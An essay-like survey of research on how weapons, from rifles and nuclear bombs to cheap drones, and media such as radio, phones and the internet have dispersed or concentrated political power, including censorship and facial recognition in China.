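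Hariri and Wingender (2025), in *Arms Diffusion, War, and Repression*, used updated data to test the connection with revolt more directly. They split autocracies at the median by how advanced their weapons were, after allowing for income. A year after a resistance movement began, the chance of democracy had risen by about 15 percentage points in the less advanced half, while the effect in the more advanced half was small and statistically insignificant. Advanced weapons also protected rulers from other kinds of overthrow, but not from military coups, presumably because the officers who carry out a coup control the weapons.

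An autocrat who expects a revolt may buy more weapons, so the correlation could mislead in either direction. To address this, *Jumping the Gun* predicts each country's weapons from what other countries had adopted, giving nearby ones more weight. This works only if the other countries' weapons have no separate effect on democracy. *A Comment on Jumping The Gun* (Sen, Maitra and Cameron, 2023) repeated the analysis and found similar results after changing the weight given to each weapon and after leaving out each country, decade and region in turn. But in its tests, the predicted weapons were also related to income, trade and war, any of which might affect democracy separately. The correlation therefore looks robust, but it is less certain that the weapons caused it.

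The data also show only whether a government had a weapon, not how many it had or whether its soldiers would use them. Most of the difference between well-armed and poorly armed autocracies arose before the Second World War and after 1989. Something else, probably superpower support, seems to have mattered more during the Cold War.

In *The Perils of Modern Arms*, Hariri and Wingender connect this research to Andreski's argument. Western European governments acquired new weapons while their economies were modernising, so demands for political rights grew along with the means to suppress them. Later, rulers elsewhere could import tanks and aircraft before their countries had a large middle class or an efficient tax office. They needed fewer soldiers and less revenue, so they had less reason to offer representation in return.

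The dates only partly fit this account. Tanks and aircraft were already important in the Second World War, when the largest armies in history fought, and the decline in army size that Onorato and colleagues found came decades later. In the 1940s, the new weapons made revolt harder but did not yet make soldiers unnecessary, so citizens could lose the ability to resist a government well before they lost the ability to bargain with it. Replacing soldiers with AI would mainly affect the ability to bargain.

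### Rifles, machine guns and empires

While European governments extended the vote at home, they conquered most of Africa and much of Asia. Quigley thought this expansion rested entirely on military superiority, which was often so great that local rulers gave in without a battle. Europeans could then tell themselves that they had expanded through trade. Steamships and quinine, which protected soldiers from malaria, also helped Europeans reach and hold places that earlier expeditions had left alone.

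Among recognised states, those with better weapons were more likely to win wars. Hariri and Wingender examined 103 wars between 1816 and 2007 and found that attackers with more advanced weapons than their opponents won 89% of the time, compared with 50% for attackers with less advanced weapons. Part of this gap reflects other advantages, since it fell from 39 to about 22 percentage points after they allowed for industrial and military resources and for democracy. Their list leaves out most colonial campaigns, in which the difference in weapons was usually greater.

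Access to rifles did not protect Lobengula, king of the Ndebele in what is now Zimbabwe. In 1888 he granted mining rights to agents of Cecil Rhodes in return for 1,000 modern rifles, ammunition and a monthly payment. Five years later, Rhodes's company invaded with a few hundred men and several Maxim guns, the first fully automatic machine guns, and destroyed his kingdom. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, British and Egyptian troops with Maxims, artillery and gunboats killed about 11,000 of their opponents and lost 48 men.

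European governments also tried to keep rifles out of African hands. The powers that signed the Brussels Act in 1890 agreed to restrict the sale of modern firearms across much of the continent. After a mutiny by Indian soldiers in 1857 grew into a major rebellion, Britain took nearly all artillery away from Indian units and usually gave them older rifles than British troops carried. An act of 1878 required most Indians to have a licence for a gun but exempted Europeans.

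Some people did use rifles to keep their independence. In 1880, the Cape Colony ordered the Sotho of southern Africa to hand over the guns they had bought with wages from the diamond mines. The Sotho fought the colony's forces until the colony gave up. The territory came under British rule in 1884, was never absorbed into South Africa and became independent as Lesotho in 1966. Resistance with private weapons worked there because the Sotho had mountains to fight in, chiefs who could organise them and an opponent with little money.

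The Boers, whom Orwell cited as a people helped by rifles, lost their war with Britain, which needed about 450,000 troops to defeat them between 1899 and 1902. More than 40,000 people died in British camps. Britain then granted the Boers self-government to win their cooperation. In 1910 they became the strongest political group in the new Union of South Africa, which denied the vote to nearly all of its Black majority. Rifles had given the Boers more power against the British Empire, and they used that power to rule people who had fewer guns.

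Ethiopia had the greatest success. Emperor Menelik II bought rifles from France, Russia and Italy, and in 1896 his army of about 100,000 defeated an Italian invasion at Adwa. He also used his rifles to conquer kingdoms to the south, where settlers and soldiers took land and made the farmers work for them. Italy invaded again in 1935. Ethiopian soldiers still had rifles, but the Italians had tanks, hundreds of aircraft and mustard gas, and they took the capital in seven months.

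## Nuclear weapons and automatic rifles after 1945

In 1945, ten years after Italy invaded Ethiopia with tanks and aircraft, American bombers destroyed two Japanese cities with one atomic bomb each. The bomb had cost about $2 billion to develop. In 1949 the Soviet army adopted the AK-47, an automatic rifle that factories could eventually make for a few dozen dollars. The bomb and the rifle are extreme cases for testing Orwell's rule about the price of weapons.

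### Orwell's forecast and what followed

In 1945 Orwell expected two or three super-states to divide the world, each ruled by a self-elected oligarchy. Unable to conquer each other, they would probably agree tacitly never to use the bomb on each other and would threaten only people who could not retaliate. Large wars might end, but a permanent "cold war" would follow. The bomb might finish "robbing the exploited classes and peoples of all power to revolt". He thought a bomb as cheap as a bicycle might have either plunged the world into barbarism or ended national sovereignty and the police state.

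He was right that few states would have the bomb. Eighty years later, nine do: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. None has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The scarce input for a bomb is enriched uranium or plutonium, which requires large plants that other governments can detect and try to stop. Secrecy about the design does not explain why so few states have one. In the 1960s, an American weapons laboratory asked a few newly qualified physicists to design a bomb from public sources, and within three years they had a credible design.

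Orwell was wrong about subject peoples. In 1945, about 750 million people, nearly a third of the world's population, lived in dependent territories, most of which became independent within thirty years. Britain and France built nuclear weapons while they were losing their empires. France tested its first bomb in the Algerian Sahara in 1960, during a war against Algerian nationalists, and conceded independence two years later.

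The oligarchies did not last as he expected either. The Soviet Union had tens of thousands of warheads when it broke up in 1991. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 36 democracies fifty years ago and 95 at the peak in 2016. The V-Dem Institute in Gothenburg, which produces the report, uses thousands of experts to score countries on elections, civil liberties and checks on government.

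The number of democracies had fallen to 87 by the end of 2025, against 92 autocracies. The decline began earlier and is much steeper when larger countries count for more. By that measure, the average level of democracy peaked in 2003 and has since fallen by 30%, to its 1978 level. About 74% of people now live in autocracies. Our World in Data, using the same classification, reports that the number of people with democratic rights fell from 3.9 billion in 2016 to 2.2 billion in 2025. India's reclassification accounts for 1.4 billion of that 1.7 billion drop, so the size of the drop depends heavily on how India is classified.

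Nuclear weapons can't explain both the rise and the decline of democracy, since they existed throughout. Nord and colleagues find that governments now moving towards autocracy most often start by censoring the media, which requires no advanced weapons. By their classification, four of the nine nuclear states are democracies and five are autocracies.

### Why the bomb matters less inside a state

A government can plausibly threaten to destroy a foreign capital with nuclear weapons, but not its own, where the explosion would kill its supporters and taxpayers along with the rebels. To stay in power, a ruler needs police and soldiers who will obey orders to arrest particular people, clear particular streets and frighten everyone else into going home. The plotters who tried to take over the Soviet government in August 1991 included the defence minister, and they cut President Gorbachev off from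 the nuclear controls. They failed within three days, largely because commanders would not storm the Russian parliament.

Nuclear weapons were also hard to use against guerrillas abroad. The United States lost in Vietnam and the Soviet Union withdrew from Afghanistan, although neither faced a nuclear-armed opponent. Guerrillas offered few targets worth a nuclear strike, and a strike would have risked a wider war and the loss of allies.

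Nuclear weapons are expensive to acquire, but the returns to additional warheads diminish quickly. North Korea has perhaps 50 warheads and the United States has several thousand, yet an American president would hesitate to invade because even one or two North Korean warheads could destroy a city. In terms of the contest function, a state that can afford its first weapons gains a great deal against a much richer one. This disperses power between states, but it also helps keep power concentrated inside North Korea by making the Kim family safer from foreign intervention.

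Nuclear weapons can also concentrate power without anyone firing them. In *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014), Elaine Scarry argues that they removed the consent that war used to require, because an American president can order a launch without asking Congress or persuading millions of people to fight. Mass conscription had given citizens some leverage over such decisions. Her argument is strongest for nuclear war, since presidents still needed soldiers for Vietnam, and resistance to the draft helped end conscription in the United States.

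### The price of a Kalashnikov

Because the superpowers avoided fighting each other directly, they backed each other's enemies. They armed and financed dozens of rebel groups across Africa, Asia and Latin America (Chenoweth 2020, *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*). Many of those groups received Kalashnikovs, the family of rifles that began with the AK-47.

Small Arms Survey's *What Price the Kalashnikov?* (2007) estimates that there are 50 to 100 million Kalashnikovs. They are less accurate and have a shorter range than comparable rifles, but they rarely jam, survive rough treatment and are simple enough for a child to use. The Soviet Union gave them away in large numbers, and other countries could copy the design. The NZ Herald reports a later Small Arms Survey estimate that there were more than a billion firearms of all kinds worldwide at the end of 2017, of which civilians held 857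 million and armies held 133 million.

Killicoat's *Weaponomics* was the first systematic attempt to measure the price of a Kalashnikov. He collected 326 observations of prices paid by buyers outside government in 115 countries between 1986 and 2005, using news stories, field reports and interviews.

| Region | Average price (US$) | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 156 | 12–500 |
| Former Soviet Union and Eastern Europe | 303 | 50–1,200 |
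| Americas | 520 | 25–2,400 |
| Asia | 631 | 40–6,000 |
| Middle East | 869 | 150–3,000 |
| Western Europe | 927 | 225–1,500 |

Rifles cost more where governments enforced their laws well, and less where neighbouring countries spent heavily on their armies, probably because some of the neighbours' weapons crossed the border. In African countries, rifles cost about $200 less than the world average, even after allowing for income, enforcement and past wars. Killicoat attributes this to porous borders, but he had no direct measure of them and only compared Africa with the rest of the world.

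He then added rifle prices to a standard model of civil war and found that the risk of war was higher where rifles were cheaper. A 10% rise in the world price would lower the risk by about 0.5%. The effect is tiny if that means half a percent of the existing risk, but substantial if it means half a percentage point, because in the data behind the original model a country had only about a 7% chance of a new civil war in any five-year period.

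It is also hard to tell whether low prices or war came first, since wars leave surplus guns that keep prices low across the region. Killicoat used several statistical techniques to isolate the effect of price, and the result held. But Small Arms Survey's *Price Watch* (2013) warns that most research in this field relies on second-hand prices, often from the media. I think the link is likely, but its size is unknown.

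Iraq shows that price is an imperfect guide to access. A Kalashnikov cost $80–$150 there before the American-led invasion of 2003. The price fell to $50–$80 when looters emptied the army's stores, then rose to $400–$800 by 2006 because so many people wanted a rifle for protection, crime or fighting. Saddam Hussein's government had left caches of rifles around the country so citizens could resist the invaders, and people hoarded and sold them. Iraqi households had owned guns for decades under his dictatorship without being able to remove him.

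### What armed groups did with power

In Somalia, clan-based rebel groups overthrew the dictator Siad Barre in 1991 and then fought each other. No government controlled the whole country afterwards. Militia leaders set up roadblocks, charged travellers and took farmland from weaker clans. Even so, *Better Off Stateless* (2007), by the economist Peter Leeson, found that most of the 18 indicators of living standards he could measure had improved after the collapse, though aid and worldwide medical progress may explain part of this. Al-Shabaab, an Islamist rebel group, later built an effective tax system. It taxes businesses even in the capital, which it does not govern, so merchants there may pay both al-Shabaab and the government without being able to vote either out.

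Somaliland, in the north, had the same rifles, but its clan elders negotiated a settlement at a long conference in 1993. Militias handed over heavy weapons and joined a common army, and voters have since replaced several presidents, most recently in 2024. The elders could make agreements that their own fighters respected, which few militia leaders further south managed.

In Afghanistan, rifles dispersed power from two superpowers to Afghans, but a small group of Afghans then concentrated it. Afghan fighters helped to drive out the Soviet army in 1989, with money from the United States and Saudi Arabia and, from 1986, American anti-aircraft missiles. Their commanders then fought over Kabul and ruled much of the country as private territories. Many Afghans at first welcomed the Taliban for removing these commanders. The Taliban fought on after the American invasion of 2001 and returned to power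 in 2021. According to the Small Arms Survey (2013), Afghans had been buying guns to protect their families because they feared that security would collapse. When the government fell, those guns did not stop the Taliban from closing secondary schools to girls or ruling without elections. Afghanistan now has one of the lowest democracy scores in the world.

Uganda's National Resistance Army is a better case for the optimists. Yoweri Museveni began the rebellion in 1981 with about 27 armed men and captured the capital in 1986. His fighters depended on villagers for food, recruits and information, much as Athens had depended on its rowers. In return, the fighters let villages elect councils that settled local disputes. Jeremy Weinstein argued in *Inside Rebellion* (2007) that poor rebel groups tend to treat civilians better than groups with diamonds or foreign sponsors do, because they depend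 more on civilians.

The dependence weakened once Museveni had a state, an army and foreign aid. The councils survived, but parliament removed the limit on presidential terms in 2005 and the age limit in 2017. In January 2026, electoral officials declared him the winner of a seventh term. Nord and colleagues classify Uganda as an electoral autocracy, a country that holds elections without the freedoms needed to make them fair.

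### Armed and unarmed campaigns

*Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008) compared 323 major campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of which aimed to remove a government, expel an occupier or secede. Campaigns that relied mainly on strikes, boycotts and protests succeeded 53% of the time, and armed campaigns 26%. This is evidence against the view that cheap rifles gave citizens power over governments, because armed movements should then have done better than unarmed ones.

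They think unarmed campaigns attract more people, because joining one requires less training and less willingness to kill. A larger crowd is more likely to include relatives and friends of soldiers and officials, who may then refuse orders. Violence against unarmed people can also turn the public and foreign governments against a regime. Soldiers facing armed rebels have more reason to fight on, since they might be killed if they surrender.

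Later data, covering 1900 to 2019, gave almost the same result: 51% of unarmed campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of armed ones. But Chenoweth reports that success has become rarer, with fewer than 34% of unarmed campaigns and only 8% of armed ones succeeding since 2010. Governments have learned to infiltrate movements and provoke them into violence, but Chenoweth attributes the decline more to changes in the movements themselves. Average peak participation in unarmed campaigns fell from 2.7% of the population in the 1990s to 1.3% after 2010, and the later campaigns relied more on demonstrations than on strikes. Chenoweth and Shay, in *Updating nonviolent campaigns*, also found that incidental violence by protesters had become more common.

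The main criticism is that the data leave out some campaigns. An armed revolt usually leaves a record even when it fails, whereas the police may break up an unarmed movement before anyone abroad hears of it. The political scientist Fabrice Lehoucq listed 13 missing South American campaigns. Eleven were unarmed, and only three of those succeeded. Chenoweth replied that Lehoucq may have used different criteria for including a campaign.

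Dworschak (2023), in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, tested how much such omissions could matter. He reran the regressions from the book that grew out of the 2008 article and found that adding a single failed unarmed campaign was enough, on average, to overturn the main finding. The result he tested was already close to the threshold for statistical significance, so this is less damaging than it sounds. In one of the two fullest models, which used only 134 campaigns, unarmed campaigns had about 2.6 times the odds of success of armed ones, but the 95% interval runs from slightly below 1 to more than 7. In three simpler models that used all 323 campaigns, unarmed campaigns had a clear advantage.

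In the other full model, which held the number of participants constant, unarmed campaigns had no significant advantage. If they win by attracting more people, that control removes part of the effect the model was supposed to measure. Still, the book marked the result as highly significant because it tested nonviolence and participation together, and a reader could easily misunderstand that marking.

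Crabtree and Holbein (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, also conclude that *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011) misreported some results and that the advantage does not hold under modest changes to the models. The book's website now has an erratum and corrected tables, dated April 2026. In August, Chenoweth and Stephan responded with a working paper, listed in Chenoweth's *Data Projects*, and called the evidence "surprisingly strong" in its title.

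Movements also choose their methods, and they may take up arms mainly against governments that have already crushed peaceful protest. Those campaigns would then fail more often even if they were unarmed. Ethnicity matters too. *Resistance Is Not Futile* (2026) found that unarmed campaigns made up only of excluded ethnic groups succeeded less often than those of privileged groups, though excluded groups still did better without weapons than with them.

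Critics have weakened the case that unarmed campaigns work better than armed ones, but they do not claim that armed campaigns work better, which matters more for Orwell's rule. During the decades when automatic rifles were cheapest and most widespread, armed movements usually lost, and unarmed people brought down governments in the Philippines, East Germany and Serbia.

### Cheap drones

Small drones may be the first weapon since the rifle to give a poor fighter a large new capability. A racing drone with an explosive charge costs a few hundred dollars and can destroy a vehicle worth millions. Most of its parts are ordinary commercial goods, many from China.

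After the army seized power in Myanmar in 2021, rebels converted commercial and agricultural drones into bombers and used them effectively. In late 2023 an alliance of armed groups captured dozens of towns and army posts. The army then bought large numbers of Chinese drones and jamming equipment and trained its own units. In 2025 it retook several important towns, including Kyaukme. Conscription, air power and Chinese pressure on the rebels also helped the army. But the rebels' early advantage resembled Hongi Hika's with muskets, which lasted until his enemies had them too.

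Syrian rebels did better, partly because they moved faster. They used home-made drones in the offensive that overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, when his army was demoralised and his allies were busy elsewhere. The rebel leader, Ahmed al-Sharaa, became president. In October 2025, local committees chose most members of a new parliament, and Sharaa had the right to appoint a third of the parliament's members.

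Other armed groups have used drones without taking over a state. In August 2025, dissident guerrillas in Colombia attacked a police helicopter with a drone, and at least twelve officers died. In Sudan, the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group at war with the army, struck Port Sudan with drones in May 2025, far from the territory the group held. In October it captured the city of El Fasher and massacred civilians. The group's drones were much more advanced than any a villager could buy, and investigators have traced weapons to the United Arab Emirates, which denies supplying them.

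Governments also use cheap drones against armed groups. Haitian security forces began attacking gangs with explosive drones in March 2025 and killed hundreds of people that year, including children. As with nuclear weapons, destroying targets was easier than governing territory, and the gangs still controlled most of the capital.

The evidence that cheap drones help weaker actors is strongest for states. In June 2025, Ukraine smuggled 117 small drones into Russia in trucks and used them to damage bombers at bases thousands of kilometres from the front. Ukraine has a smaller army than Russia, and without cheap drones it would probably have lost more territory. But making more than two million of them in 2024 took factories, engineers, foreign money and a government able to organise all three. Russia built its own industry in response, and on one night in September 2025 it launched about 800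 drones and decoys at Ukraine. A rebel group can buy the same drone as either army, but it can't afford to replace thousands of them every week.

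## Radio, mobile phones and the internet, 1920 to 2026

Radio widened the gap that printing had left between readers and publishers. One transmitter could reach millions of homes at once, including homes where nobody could read, but people with just a radio set could only listen. Mobile phones later let ordinary users send messages, and the internet let them publish to strangers.

### Radio

Before the First World War, thousands of amateurs built their own radio transmitters and talked to each other. But stations that share a frequency drown each other out, which gave governments a reason to license transmitters. By the late 1920s, most countries had left broadcasting to a state body or a limited number of companies. The German playwright Bertolt Brecht argued in 1932 that radio should let listeners speak as well as hear.

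In Germany, the state postal company and private investors set up nine regional broadcasters in 1923 and 1924. By the end of 1933, the country had almost 5 million radio subscriptions for 65 million people. Subscribers paid 2 marks a month, about two hours' wages for a skilled worker, and had no say in what the stations broadcast.

*Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) describes how control of these stations changed. Radio largely avoided politics until 1929, when the government began to broadcast news and speeches that favoured it. It kept Communists off the air and gave the Nazis almost no time. In the second half of 1932, it put the regional companies under the Interior Ministry and ordered them to give ministers an hour of airtime a day. Hitler took over this centralised system when he became chancellor on 30 January 1933. In the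 five weeks before the March election, Nazi officials spoke on the radio 28 times, compared with four times in the previous ten years.

The same transmitters had therefore carried opposite messages, so Adena and colleagues could test whether radio's effect on votes changed direction. They calculated signal strength in 958 districts from each transmitter's location and power and the surrounding terrain, and compared changes in the Nazi vote between elections. The Nazis gained less in districts with good reception than elsewhere in September 1930, but more in March 1933.

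| Election | Actual Nazi vote | Estimated vote without radio |
|---|---|---|
| September 1930 | 18.2% | 22.3% |
| March 1933 | 43.9% | 41.0% |

The reversal is good evidence that the content of the broadcasts mattered. Cities had better reception than villages and differed from them in many other ways, but the study also compared each district with itself over time. It found that radio had no effect on political outcomes before the stations carried political news.

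Radio's effect in 1933 was small but may have given the Nazi coalition its majority. The Nazis' nationalist partners won 8% of the vote, so without radio the coalition might have had 49% instead of 52%. But the government had already arrested Communist leaders and suspended most civil liberties before the election, and a slightly worse result would probably not have stopped it.

Radio also helped the Nazis after they consolidated power, though not everywhere. In towns with a history of anti-Semitism, such as those that had attacked Jews during the Black Death of 1348–50, better reception led to more deportations of Jews and more anti-Semitic letters to a Nazi newspaper. In towns where anti-Semitism had been weak, better reception had the opposite effect. Listeners could reject what they heard, but they couldn't broadcast a reply. The government was confident enough in this arrangement to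 organise production of a cheap radio set, and the share of households with a radio rose from a third in 1934 to 65% in 1938.

### Hate radio in Rwanda

Extremists from Rwanda's Hutu majority launched the radio station RTLM in July 1993. After the president's plane was shot down in April 1994, Hutu extremists seized the government and the station began broadcasting on its behalf. RTLM urged listeners to kill members of the Tutsi minority and made clear that the government would not punish anyone who did. Soldiers, militias and civilians killed at least 500,000 Tutsi by July.

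*Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) estimated the station's effect by comparing radio reception in each Rwandan village with the number of people later prosecuted there. Hills block radio signals irregularly, so nearby villages had different reception for reasons that should have been unrelated to attitudes to Tutsi. About 77,000 people faced prosecution for organised violence, mostly by militias, and 432,000 for less organised killings and assaults.

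Participation in the violence was 12 to 13% higher for each standard deviation of additional coverage. Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about 51,000 perpetrators, or 10% of the total, to RTLM. Reception of a station that did not call for genocide had no effect. RTLM had a greater influence on militias, accounting for about 22,000 of their members, or 29%. Of these, 16,000 joined because of reception in neighbouring villages and 6,000 because of reception in their own. The broadcasts may have persuaded a few local organisers, who then recruited others face to face.

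Danning (2018) argues in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?* that radio reception may be a poor guide to who was listening. A third of households owned a radio, but by Yanagizawa-Drott's measure only a fifth of the population had reception. Rwandans often listened in groups, and many farmed on slopes, where the signal was better. One militia member spent his mornings on the roof of his shop with a radio to his ear, then climbed down to tell people what he had heard. According to FIRE's *Research casts more doubt on the assumption that 'hate speech' causes violence*, Danning also removed reception from Yanagizawa-Drott's model and found that the model predicted the violence almost as well without it.

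These criticisms make the 10% figure less certain but don't refute it. Random errors in measuring who listened would normally make the effect look too small. A factor could also cause a tenth of the violence and still add little to a prediction of it. A more serious problem is that terrain may have affected where people lived and worked as well as what they could hear, which could bias the estimate in either direction.

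The political scientist Scott Straus interviewed 210 perpetrators and found that local people had mobilised most of them. The most extreme broadcasts came after most of the killing. He concludes in *Rethinking Rwanda's "Radio Machete"* (2019) that radio had "marginal and conditional effects" and may have spurred on some important killers. This roughly agrees with Yanagizawa-Drott's account of the militias, and both suggest that RTLM mainly helped people who were already organised and had state support.

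Radios can also pick up foreign stations, and the Nazis prosecuted people who listened to them. Danning cites research on Italy late in the Second World War that linked BBC reception to resistance activity. But he also cites a study of East Germany that found no more protest where people could watch West German television than where they couldn't.

### Phones, rebels and informers

Mobile phones let people send messages without a broadcaster's approval. In much of Africa, where landlines had never arrived, they were the first way to talk directly to someone far away. *Technology and Collective Action* (Pierskalla and Hollenbach 2013) argues that mobile phones make rebellion easier to organise. Rebels, like the members of town leagues, are tempted to leave the fighting to others, but phones let leaders check on distant fighters. Phones also help leaders time attacks and spread news of government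 atrocities.

To test this, they divided Africa into 10,674 squares, each about 55 km across, and compared phone coverage in 2007 with deadly organised violence in 2008. Squares with coverage were more likely to have violence, after allowing for population, income, earlier conflict and distance from the capital. The pattern also appeared when they followed the same squares over three years. Coverage raised the chance of a recorded conflict in the following year by 0.5 to 1 percentage point, a large increase given that only 3.3% of squares had any such violence in 2008.

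Shapiro and Weidmann (2015), in *Is the Phone Mightier Than the Sword?*, found the reverse in Iraq. They combined records of attacks between 2004 and 2009 with data from Zain, the country's largest phone company. Districts with better coverage had fewer insurgent attacks. Around towers that brought a signal to a new area, violence fell by about 40% of its average level. It did not fall similarly around towers that only added capacity in areas with an existing signal, so the drop probably came from phone access rather than something else about the places where Zain was building.

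The African data could explain part of the disagreement. Journalists are more likely to hear about an attack if witnesses can phone someone, so new mobile coverage could increase the number of reports without increasing violence. Pierskalla and Hollenbach reply that they counted only events with at least one death and that coverage had a weaker effect far from capitals, where underreporting should be worst. Shapiro and Weidmann calculate that the bias would have to be very large to explain the whole result, but they think the true effect is probably smaller than the estimate.

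The rest of the difference may depend on what a government can do with information. In Shapiro and Siegel (2015), in *Coordination and security*, phones help rebels coordinate, but they also help civilians inform on rebels in private and give the government calls to intercept. In simplified form, civilians in their model inform when

γ × (A − B) > (1 − α) × r

Here A is how well off civilians expect to be if the government controls the area, and B is the same for rebel control. γ is the government's ability to turn information into control of territory, r is the rebels' punishment for informing, and α is the chance that a phone protects the informer from that punishment. Rebel violence lowers B, so rebels who want civilians to stay silent have to limit their attacks.

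Suppose r is 4 and γ is 0.5. Without phones, civilians inform once the gap between A and B is more than 8. If phones protect half the informers, a gap of 4 is enough, and the rebels have to become less violent to keep the gap below 4. Violence can therefore fall even if nobody informs. If γ is only 0.05, the thresholds are 80 without phones and 40 with them. The gap may never reach either one, and the main effect of phones is then to help the rebels organise.

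American and Iraqi forces could intercept calls and act on tips, but many African governments could not. The model therefore reasonably explains the two results, though Shapiro and Siegel designed it for strong governments and no one has tested it directly on this comparison. The huge American military presence also made Iraq an unusual case.

Rebels disagreed about whether phones helped them. The Taliban ordered phone companies to switch off their towers at night so that villagers could not call in tips. Iraqi insurgents spared the towers and threatened companies that were slow to build them, although the network seems to have hurt the insurgency.

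Protesters need larger numbers and less secrecy than rebels do. In *Liberation Technology*, Manacorda and Tesei (2019) studied protests across Africa from 1998 to 2012 and found that mobile phones increased protest only during economic downturns. When growth fell by about 4 percentage points, the number of protests per person rose by 8 to 23% more in areas with full coverage than in areas with none. To test whether phones caused the difference, they used differences in how often lightning strikes, because lightning damages equipment and slows the spread of networks. Before phones arrived, places with more lightning had no unusual pattern of protest.

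An economic downturn gives people a grievance and leaves them with less paid work to miss if they protest. *Liberation Technology*, a Microeconomic Insights summary of the research, reports that phones then help people protest about equally by spreading information and by letting them coordinate. The effect was strongest in autocracies and in countries where the state controlled the traditional media. Governments still had good reason to allow phone networks, because the economic benefits could outweigh the risk of unrest.

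### From open protocols to large platforms

Many early users expected the internet to disperse power. It had no central transmitter for a government to seize, and anyone with a connected computer could publish. In 1996 the American writer John Perry Barlow told the world's governments in a declaration of independence for cyberspace, "You have no sovereignty where we gather." Four years later, President Bill Clinton said China's efforts to control the internet were like trying to nail jelly to a wall.

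The internet's technical design supported this view. Its main protocols, the rules that let different computers exchange data, were public, so any network could connect to the others without buying a licence. Tim Berners-Lee developed the web at CERN, a physics laboratory near Geneva, and CERN gave up its rights to the software in 1993. People could run their own sites and email servers and reach users everywhere.

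But the protocols only moved messages and pages between computers. They did not help people find a page, recognise a friend, block spam or get paid, so companies built services that did. These services worked better with more users. Google could improve its search results by seeing what people clicked on. On a social network, each new member gave everyone else another person to contact.

Suppose one network has 90 members and another has 10. The larger has nine times as many members but 89 times as many possible pairs of contacts (4,005 compared with 45). A newcomer will usually join the larger one, even if the smaller one has better software. Anyone who leaves the larger network by themselves loses touch with the people who stay. Returns to scale can therefore favour a few companies even while access to the underlying technology remains open.

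Companies also closed connections they had once left open. In 2013 Google began replacing its chat service, which had exchanged messages with outside services through an open protocol, with one that didn't. Twitter began restricting outside apps in 2012 and ended free access to its data in 2023. Facebook bought Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014, before either could become a larger rival. Email is still open, but most people use a few big providers, whose spam filters can make it difficult to run a small mail server.

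In 2024 an American judge ruled that Google, which handled about 90% of searches, had illegally maintained a monopoly. In November 2025 another judge rejected the government's monopoly case against Meta, Facebook's owner, because Meta faced competition from TikTok and YouTube. Large platforms can therefore lose users to new rivals, though the rivals are usually large companies too. People can set up their own server on Mastodon, a social network that uses an open protocol, but they reach a much smaller audience there.

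The platforms let billions of people publish, but they also gave a few executives the power to decide who could reach an audience. In January 2021, Twitter and Facebook suspended President Donald Trump's accounts while he was still in office. Governments can also use this power by putting pressure on the companies. Most people got their apps from stores run by Apple and Google, and later that year both companies removed a voting guide by the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny after Russian officials threatened their local employees with prosecution.

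### Mobile internet and trust in government

The spread of 3G, the first mobile networks fast enough for easy web browsing and video, is a broad test of the early expectations. Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya's *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (2019) combined maps of 3G coverage with surveys of 840,537 people in 116 countries from 2008 to 2017. The paper compared regions of the same country that got 3G at different times, and used lightning to predict where networks would spread slowly.

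In an average region, 39% of the population gained 3G coverage over the decade. This reduced confidence in the national government by 2.5 percentage points, from an average of 51%. At that rate, going from no coverage to full coverage would reduce confidence by about 6.4 points. The share of people who thought their government was corrupt rose by 1.4 points. Confidence did not fall before 3G arrived, and older 2G networks did not have the same effect.

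Where governments censored the internet, 3G did not reduce confidence in them, even though it brought more people online. Confidence fell most where the internet was free but the government controlled newspapers and television, presumably because people learned things online that they could not have learned elsewhere. In the least corrupt countries, such as Denmark and Switzerland, 3G increased confidence. People seem to have become more critical only when what they learned was worse than they had expected.

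Guriev and colleagues also studied 102 elections in 33 European democracies. The average expansion of 3G reduced governing parties' vote share by 4.7 percentage points. Right-wing populists gained 4.6 points and left-wing populists 3.6, while other opposition parties gained nothing. Populist governing parties lost votes too. Mobile internet therefore dispersed power by making it easier to remove whoever held office. This effect may not last if elected populists weaken the courts and media that could help to remove them later.

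The researchers could not determine how much of the lost confidence came from accurate information. People in regions with 3G became more aware of real corruption scandals, such as those in the Panama Papers, a leak of records about secret offshore companies. But the researchers also describe how supporters of Jair Bolsonaro spread false stories through WhatsApp during Brazil's 2018 election.

### Censorship and facial recognition in China

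China proved Clinton wrong by having the companies that carried messages censor them. Its government filters foreign traffic at a small number of gateways and makes domestic platforms delete what it prohibits. In a 2013 study of millions of Chinese social media posts, Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found that censors left up many harsh criticisms of the government. The censors were much more likely to delete posts about events that might bring crowds together, including posts that supported the government. This let citizens complain individually but made it hard for them to organise.

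People who can get uncensored information do not necessarily look for it. In a study published in 2019, Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave students in Beijing free tools for bypassing censorship. Nearly half never used the tools, and almost none of the others spent time on foreign news sites. Students became interested only after the researchers also encouraged them to read such sites for a few months. Chinese censorship therefore works partly because most people do not know what they are missing and do not look for it.

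Police who want to prevent protests also need to know who attends them. This used to take many people. In 1989, East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 employees and at least 170,000 informers to watch 16 million people. Police with facial recognition cameras can identify people in a crowd using far fewer staff.

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) tested whether facial recognition helps the Chinese government keep control. Its data included 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020 and nearly 3 million government contracts, according to ScienceBlog. After local unrest, authorities bought more facial-recognition systems, and these purchases reduced later unrest.

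Places with more unrest buy more cameras, so the study also compared how places responded to good weather, when people are more likely to protest. Good weather led to less unrest in places that had already bought more facial recognition than in places that had bought less. However, the records of unrest came from news reports, so some of the difference could reflect tighter censorship in the places with more facial recognition.

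The companies that won these contracts also developed more software, including products for commercial customers. MIT News describes a cycle in which the government uses the technology to suppress dissent and its spending helps the industry advance. A private company can own the software and sell it widely, but only the state has a national database of faces and police who can arrest the people the software identifies.

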